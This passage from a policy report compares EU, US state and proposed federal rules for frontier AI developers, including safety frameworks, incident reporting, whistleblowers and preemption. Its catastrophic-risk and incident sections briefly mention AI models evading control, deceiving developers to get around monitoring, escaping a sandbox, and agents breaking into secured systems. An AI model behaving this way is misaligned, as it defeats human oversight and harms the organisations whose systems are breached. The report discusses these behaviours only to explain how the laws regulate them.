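| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Developers' duties under the chapter on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Article 113, on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page, delayed the article on fines, and the powers to investigate and order changes also began in August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the interval as a grace period in which developers could work with the AI Office to meet the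 standards. Some press reports, including one in Financial Express, gave August 2026 as the date the duties began. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, correctly separates the two dates.

*Older models*, those released before August 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. This matters little for the newest frontier models, which came out after August 2025 and had to comply at once. It could matter for models that developers keep updating. Because a developer's later training counts as part of the same model, a company could argue that a model first sold in June 2025 keeps its extra time even after substantial improvements. The Commission might well resist this argument if the updated model were much more dangerous than the original.

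The Omnibus delayed the rules for *high-risk uses* by 16 months and those for high-risk AI in regulated products by 12. According to its recitals, the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. These problems did not affect the model duties in the same way, because developers already had the Code and the AI Office enforces those duties. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force. *Article 55*, a page on the same site, confirms that the article's wording has not changed since the EU adopted the Act.

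The two *new bans* cover realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and child sexual abuse material. The bans apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots and image generators, but they still affect frontier developers, most of which sell products built on their own models.

Both apply to a product designed to make such material. They also apply to a general product if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes and the company has no reasonable safeguards to prevent this. The Omnibus gives refusal training, filters and the cleaning of training data as examples of safeguards. The Commission had already opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under another law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images from the Grok chatbot appeared on the platform.

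### Criticisms of the Code

One criticism is that developers judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In the example, the developer had to add strong safeguards because it chose a safety margin of five. A competitor that chose a margin of two would need those safeguards only at 13 or more programs, so it could release an identical model without them. Each company could write a plausible explanation for its choice, and each would save time and money by choosing the smaller margin.

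Defenders of the Code can reply that the developer's judgment isn't final. The developer must write down its criteria before it knows the results, justify them and show them to the AI Office, which can object. Scientists also don't agree on how many test programs a model must exploit before it endangers hospitals. A number fixed in law could soon be out of date, and developers might train their models to stay just below it. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu defending the chapter acknowledges that the drafting involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

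This reply is convincing only if the AI Office has enough staff to examine each case closely. It gained 38 staff in July 2026, according to an AP report carried by Financial Express, and is supported by a panel of 60 independent experts. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, within the normal budget procedure. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, because a weak safety margin is easy to miss in a long report and matters most in a model close to a dangerous tier.

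The opposite criticism is that the Code adds burdens that are not in the Act. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code went far beyond the Act's scope. He had a point about the details, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, six-monthly updates, forecasts of future abilities or a four-week deadline for a framework.

The usual answer is that nobody has to sign, and that the Act's general duties require some method anyway, since a developer can hardly "assess and mitigate" a risk without deciding how much of it to accept. But the Code is less optional if the Commission also uses it to judge developers who haven't signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter soon after its publication as a "minimum standard of practice", and a gap analysis treats it similarly.

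Kaplan's objection is therefore stronger against the Code's timetables and formats than against its main steps. A non-signatory could reasonably argue that yearly reports are enough for a model that has barely changed, but could much less easily argue that Article 55 lets it release the model in the example without testing whether the model can attack a hospital.

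## What do US state laws require of frontier developers?

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report the risks of each new model. None of the three laws prescribes particular safeguards or sets a level of acceptable risk. California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states copied most of its text. A similar bill in Utah stalled in March 2026 after the White House opposed it.

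### The definition of catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

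- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

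California's definition is much narrower than the EU's systemic risk, which has no minimum number of victims and can include the manipulation of large populations. Its wording on cyberattacks also leaves a gap. In the ransomware scenario from the European example, a criminal group uses a coding agent to attack hospitals. If the agent runs the attack by itself and more than 50 patients die, the attack clearly fits the definition. If the criminals direct the agent at every step, a developer could argue that the attack had human oversight and falls outside the definition, even with the same number of deaths. A developer can still cover such attacks in its framework, but SB 53 does not clearly require it.

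### The safety framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national, international and industry standards;
2. setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
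5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

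The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time without the state's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security from the published version if it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

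Under California's SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework breaks state law, and the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

### Reports on released models and internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

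Large developers must also include in the report summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put this in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. A developer can disclose that its model has reached a dangerous threshold and still release the model if its framework permits it.

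Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

### False statements and whistleblowers

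SB 53 forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are lawful if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover a blog post or an interview with a chief executive.

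Outsiders will rarely be able to tell that such a statement is false, so the whistleblower rules are important. A frontier developer must not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. It also cannot use a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent the report. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

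SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A billing software engineer who saw evidence of a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of legal violations, while SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law.

A covered employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award the employee legal fees and order a temporary halt to the retaliation during the case.

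Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company does not have to share it with that director.

### What New York and Illinois changed

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois both adopted its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework subjects almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing "the same core regulatory template".

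New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
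| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how the developer "handles" them | Same as California |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year, from January 2027 |
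| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes, but without California's special court rules |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

New York's most important addition is probably its rule-making power. The text published by the New York State Senate lets the new office adopt regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements. For example, the office could require developers to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. New York can therefore expand its disclosure rules without passing another statute. It is less clear whether the office could also set capability thresholds or require particular safeguards.

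New York also requires large developers to have a current *disclosure statement* before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. This resembles a licence, but a developer does not have to show that its model is safe in order to file. Developers share the cost of running the state's oversight office. Illinois adopted much the same system.

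The Illinois General Assembly added the yearly audit and required large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check the claims more easily. The law's framework requirement starts late, but this makes little practical difference to a company that already needs a framework in California.

The Illinois law requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. California's SB 53 contains all three, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger internal whistleblower duties among the Illinois law's distinctive features. The Illinois law gives employees less help in court than SB 53 does, because it omits California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees and creates no private right to sue. An Illinois employee who suffers retaliation would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower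 Act. New York's law has no whistleblower section, so employees there also depend on general employment law.

The American Enterprise Institute's comparison *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) covers California, New York and Illinois. Crowell & Moring write that, even without federal action, the three states have created "essentially a national framework" for AI safety and transparency. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. One reason to agree is that the state laws share wording, so if a California court decides what it means to "comply with" a framework, judges in New York and Illinois may well follow its reasoning.

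### How Utah's bill failed

Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the revised version of the bill, would have required developers of certain frontier models to publish and implement safety plans, publish summaries of their risk assessments and respect whistleblower protections. It would also have required a child-protection plan, which SB 53 does not require.

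The bill reached the floor of the Utah House on 5 February. Members "circled" it, or postponed debate on it, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that the White House was also pressing Fiefia to abandon the bill. On 3 March the bill went back to the House Rules Committee, as the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker shows, and it never reached the Senate.

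KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* attributes the bill's failure to the White House. That is plausible, although the Utah House had postponed the bill a week before the date of the memo, so other doubts may have contributed. The White House has no formal say in a state legislature, but its opinion influences legislators of the president's party. It also called the bill unfixable, so Fiefia had no amendment to offer in return for its support.

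Some conservatives disagreed with the White House. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) defended HB 286 as a measured bill that created no new regulatory agency or private right to sue. In May, Republicans in the Illinois House joined a unanimous vote for SB 315, which has a similar core and also requires an audit.

### Choosing the safeguards and being held to them

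In all three states, the developer chooses its own safeguards, publishes them and is then legally bound by them. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made the frameworks mandatory and left most of their content to the companies.

Like SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice lets developers write their own frameworks, but it prescribes much more of the process. For example, SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds", which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The Code requires measurable risk tiers, with at least one above the model's current level.

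| Part of the framework | SB 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it | Four named risks, plus any other systemic risks the developer identifies |
| Thresholds | Developer describes its approach | Measurable tiers, with a safety margin |
| Decision to release | Developer describes how it reviews risks and safeguards | No release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable |
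| Outside evaluators | Developer describes how it uses them | Required, with some exceptions |
| Timing | No deadline tied to a particular model; yearly review | Ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release; yearly review |
| Readers | The public, with redactions | The AI Office, without redactions; the public gets a summary only when necessary |

California's SB 53 gives the public more information than the EU's Code does, but gives regulators less. Under SB 53, researchers can read a developer's whole framework, apart from redactions, and compare it with those of its competitors. Under the Code, the AI Office sees everything and can object, but researchers may see nothing.

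A common objection to California's approach is that a developer can comply with the law by following a weak framework. Suppose the developer in the European example trains a larger model, covered by SB 53, that can exploit 12 of 40 test programs. If the developer's framework promises strong safeguards for any model that can exploit ten or more, releasing this one with ordinary safeguards is a clear violation. If the framework instead sets the threshold at "a serious increase in attackers' abilities", as judged by senior staff, the attorney general would find it very hard to prove a violation. The developer could also have set the threshold at 20 programs and complied easily.

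SB 53 therefore gives a cautious company a reason to remove numbers from its framework, since it could break any precise promise it makes. New York's requirement to describe the safeguards "in detail" should reduce this problem, especially if the new office enforces it strictly. However, a developer could still choose a very high threshold and describe it in detail.

Critics raised similar concerns before the law took effect. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that California had traded away safety and liability provisions.

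Supporters reply that publication lets others compare the frameworks and press for stronger ones. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature states that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". If one developer restricts access at ten programs and another only at 20, journalists, business customers and legislators can ask the second company to explain the difference. Legislators also learn which practices work before they make any compulsory. Without published frameworks, they would have to write detailed rules for a technology that its developers understand much better than they do.

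This reply has some merit, but comparison is difficult when companies use different tests and describe their thresholds in different terms. Illinois's machine-readable summaries make the results easier to collect but don't standardize the tests. Publication could also weaken standards. A developer that sees its competitors promising less may decide that its own framework is too strict, and the law allows it to lower its thresholds if it publishes the change and a justification.

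California's government has begun to move away from this approach. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also told agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws about independent verifiers and auditors.

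The recommendations that followed on 18 November would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they also include independent testing throughout training and deployment, an emergency shutdown power, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53 as enacted contains none of these proposals. With a baseline in place, a developer could no longer comply just by following a weak framework. The state would have to decide how much dangerous ability is too much, which even the EU's Code initially leaves to the developer.

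## What has the US federal government done, and what is before Congress?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws, asked developers for early access to some models, and obtained a voluntary pledge from six companies. The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials binding powers over frontier developers. As introduced, it would also stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing much of their own frontier AI laws.

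### The campaign against state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then turned to his executive powers. Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy in place of 50 different state ones. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on indirect pressure:

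- *Lawsuits*: the attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, for example because they interfere with commerce between states.
- *Money*: the Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States that have them lose part of their federal broadband funding, and agencies were to consider similar conditions for other grants.
- *Federal standards*: the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers.

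The order's main example of a bad state law is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But a federal disclosure standard could displace parts of SB 53. The Commerce Department also had to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose information, and all three state frontier laws depend on such disclosure.

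These measures have had more political than legal effect. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Colorado law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled. In July the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's director, Alan Butler, says the president has no such authority either.

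The White House asked Congress for the missing authority on 20 March 2026. Its legislative framework, which is still a proposal, would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The White House had already promised in the December order that the proposal would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and their own AI purchases. EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

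### Early access to new models

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order of 2 June 2026 as a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary procedure for models with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer can ask whether its unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together.

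Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to hospital security teams on 1 October. Officials could start testing it on 1 September and use the month to find and repair software flaws that the model can exploit. If they thought the model too dangerous to release, they could try to persuade the developer to wait, but the order would not let them block the release.

The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). This instruction relies on existing criminal law and adds no duties for developers.

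On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large AI companies to settle how the government would deal with frontier models. The administration kept the resulting rulebook private, and smaller AI companies were unhappy (Nolan, 2026). The details of cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, which is a good reason to hide those details but not the whole procedure. Small companies need to know what officials expect of them, and outsiders can't judge whether early access works without knowing what the participants agreed to.

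### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The Accord of 29 September asks for less government involvement than the June order. It describes four layers of control, all of them inside the company or arranged by it:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The Accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
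2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. This could create antitrust problems, because the law may prohibit competitors from agreeing to restrain their products. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

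Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency supervises it. According to the National Law Review, it also doesn't define an independent auditor, set qualifications or test methods, require anyone to publish the results, or specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. If an auditor found that a coding agent's misuse filters failed against simple attacks, the company could tell its board committee and release the agent anyway, without telling the government or the agent's users.

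The Accord would still improve on the existing practice of a company that has no independent audit or board oversight. Banking regulators require a similar structure of internal controls, independent tests and board oversight, but banks also have supervisors who can act on the findings. The Accord resembles the commitments President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023, which were also voluntary.

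On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have until 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report may influence what the president is willing to sign, but it won't bind developers.

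### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan published their first proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. The 269-page discussion draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

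Many Democrats thought the draft conceded too much. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Representative Ted Lieu, said it could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

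LawAI preferred to improve the draft. It argued that the government, caught by surprise earlier, had improvised a response using powers not designed for frontier AI and had given the affected company no due process. Legislation could give officials clearer powers and companies a way to challenge them.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the draft's part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Most of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk comes from California, but the bill goes further than the state laws in several ways.

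#### Frameworks with a federal minimum

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would set minimum requirements for large developers' safety frameworks and review them every year. A company could therefore fail to comply because its framework was too weak, whereas California mainly requires a company to follow the framework it wrote. How much this helps depends on how specific the regulations are. A rule requiring "clear thresholds" would change little, but one requiring measurable thresholds for cyberattacks would prevent a company from relying on vague promises.

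Unlike the three state laws, the bill also has a general test of acceptable risk for very large developers. An outside verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both the probability and the size of the harm. Suppose a model brings $1 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so the model would pass. With a 1 in 20 chance, the expected damage is $2.5 billion and the model would fail.

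Nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of 100, and whether the model passed would then depend on which one the company had hired. The test also counts benefits regardless of who receives them. A very profitable model could pass even though most of the danger falls on people who never use it.

#### Audits and verification

The text published by the US House of Representatives would require independent yearly compliance audits of large developers. Neither the developer nor its auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

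A very large developer's federally licensed verifier would send its findings to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems, and the verifier another seven to judge whether this is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could issue an emergency order.

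#### Incident reports

A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The bill does not define "loss of control", so a company might dispute whether the term covers an agent that briefly escapes its sandbox during a test.

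The bill has no whistleblower section. Officials would depend on developers, auditors and verifiers for most of their information, although members of the public could also report incidents.

### What would happen to the state laws?

Section 9(b) of the bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new", but the summary and the word "enforce" suggest that the sponsors meant to override them.

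States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they do not clearly fall within any of the three areas. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

Section 9(b) has two problems that the sponsors could fix without abandoning national rules.

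The first is timing, because the preemption would take effect immediately but several federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the states would have to stop enforcing their rules that day. Federal law would require transparency reports at once, but the under secretary would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and companies would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. Licensed verifiers would start even later. For up to a year, no law would require a large developer to have a framework, even in California, which requires one now. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

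The second problem is that the federal duties apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, while the preemption covers developers of any AI model. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is below that threshold, so its developer would have no duties under the bill, and California could not require a catastrophic-risk report on the model either. Yet California's legislature warned that smaller developers' models might one day need further legislation.

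The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Section 9(b) of the July bill covers fewer of those laws but has no expiry date.

### Trahan's rewrite

On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised bill, which replaces Section 9(b) with floor preemption. The federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, the revised bill would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of models to design their successors.

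The full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

Without the text, it isn't clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective, or how. Utah's failed HB 286, for example, would have given developers 15 days to report safety incidents to the state and given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but the bill gives whistleblowers no such right. A court that compared the laws as a whole could find either one more protective. If it compared them duty by duty, the federal deadline would replace Utah's and the right to sue would survive. Comparing duty by duty seems better because a state wouldn't lose the rest of its law over one weak provision, but developers would have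 to work out which parts of each law still applied.

### Should there be one national rule?

Supporters of a single rule argue that differing state laws waste money and slow the adoption of AI. In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding the states' AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget by the end of 2035.

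About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue. CCIA reasons that preemption would lead companies to adopt AI faster, which would make the economy more productive and increase tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption had only half the assumed effect on tax revenue, the savings would fall by about $280 billion.

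The estimate is also a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act. Wagener's analysis covered state AI laws in general, counting 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, whereas Section 9(b) would displace rules in only three areas. The main state laws it targets also share most of their wording, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work for California in New York and Illinois. The costs would rise if New York used its rule-making power to set different requirements or if other states wrote very different laws.

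At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued more concretely that some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This conflict is real, but the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it, because it explicitly leaves age verification to the states. Schruers also warned about costs for small businesses, but few of them train models using more than 10^26 operations.

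A better argument for national rules on catastrophic risk is that a cyberattack that begins in one state can harm people in all of them, and only the federal government has classified information about hostile states and their weapons. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, accepted at the same panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep control of subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

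He objects that Congress has not acted, and that states can meanwhile try different approaches and show federal lawmakers what works. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The three-year limit was in the June draft. The bill introduced in July would make the ban permanent, which strengthens his concern. Between the June draft and the panel, AI agents broke into several companies' systems, California's governor ordered new safety plans, and Trahan began revising her own bill. A state bound by Section 9(b) could not have responded to the break-ins by requiring new incident reports from developers.

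Butler wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections that states have developed. Courts could then apply ordinary conflict preemption, which displaces a state law when a company cannot obey both it and the federal law, or when the state law obstructs Congress's aims. States could still add duties, so companies would face different rules in different states. Schruers's priority is a "harmonized national approach", which a federal minimum would only partly provide.

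National rules are easier to defend when they are at least as strong as the state laws they replace and already in operation. The FRONTIER Act's audits and federal minimum requirements help it meet the first condition, but its lack of a whistleblower section counts against it. The Act fails the second condition until its delayed duties begin. A ceiling that took effect only once the federal system was working would give companies uniform rules without the interim gap, but states would still lose the ability to respond to new dangers. Floor preemption preserves that ability but makes the rules less uniform.

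### The rival bills

Other proposals would go further than the FRONTIER Act or make developers pay for harm after it happens. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main ones.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu | Companies must be technically able to shut down their AI systems; the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
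| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | No release of superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Rep. Ro Khanna | No models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails are in place; criminal penalties for staff who deploy unauthorised systems |
| SAFE AI Act | Sen. Mark Warner | Testing and verification of models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology; a ban on software meant to bypass safety controls |
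| AI Agent Accountability Act | Sens. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | A right to sue over hacking by AI agents |
| CLAIM Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | A similar right to sue |

The Sanders-Casar bill differs most from the FRONTIER Act, which is meant to make continued development safer. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running despite attempts to shut it down. An OpenAI agent entered secured systems without permission in July 2026, so models can already do at least one of these things. The definition would therefore need careful wording to distinguish a future superintelligence from models already on sale.

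Under liability bills, lawmakers don't have to define a dangerous model in advance. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue and a court would decide who should pay. That gives developers a financial reason to be careful, but it works poorly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

### What the new majorities can change

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

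From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings and votes. They can also investigate AI companies and federal agencies without the president's consent. A committee could, for example, demand the unpublished August rulebook or ask developers for records of their safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from their committees.

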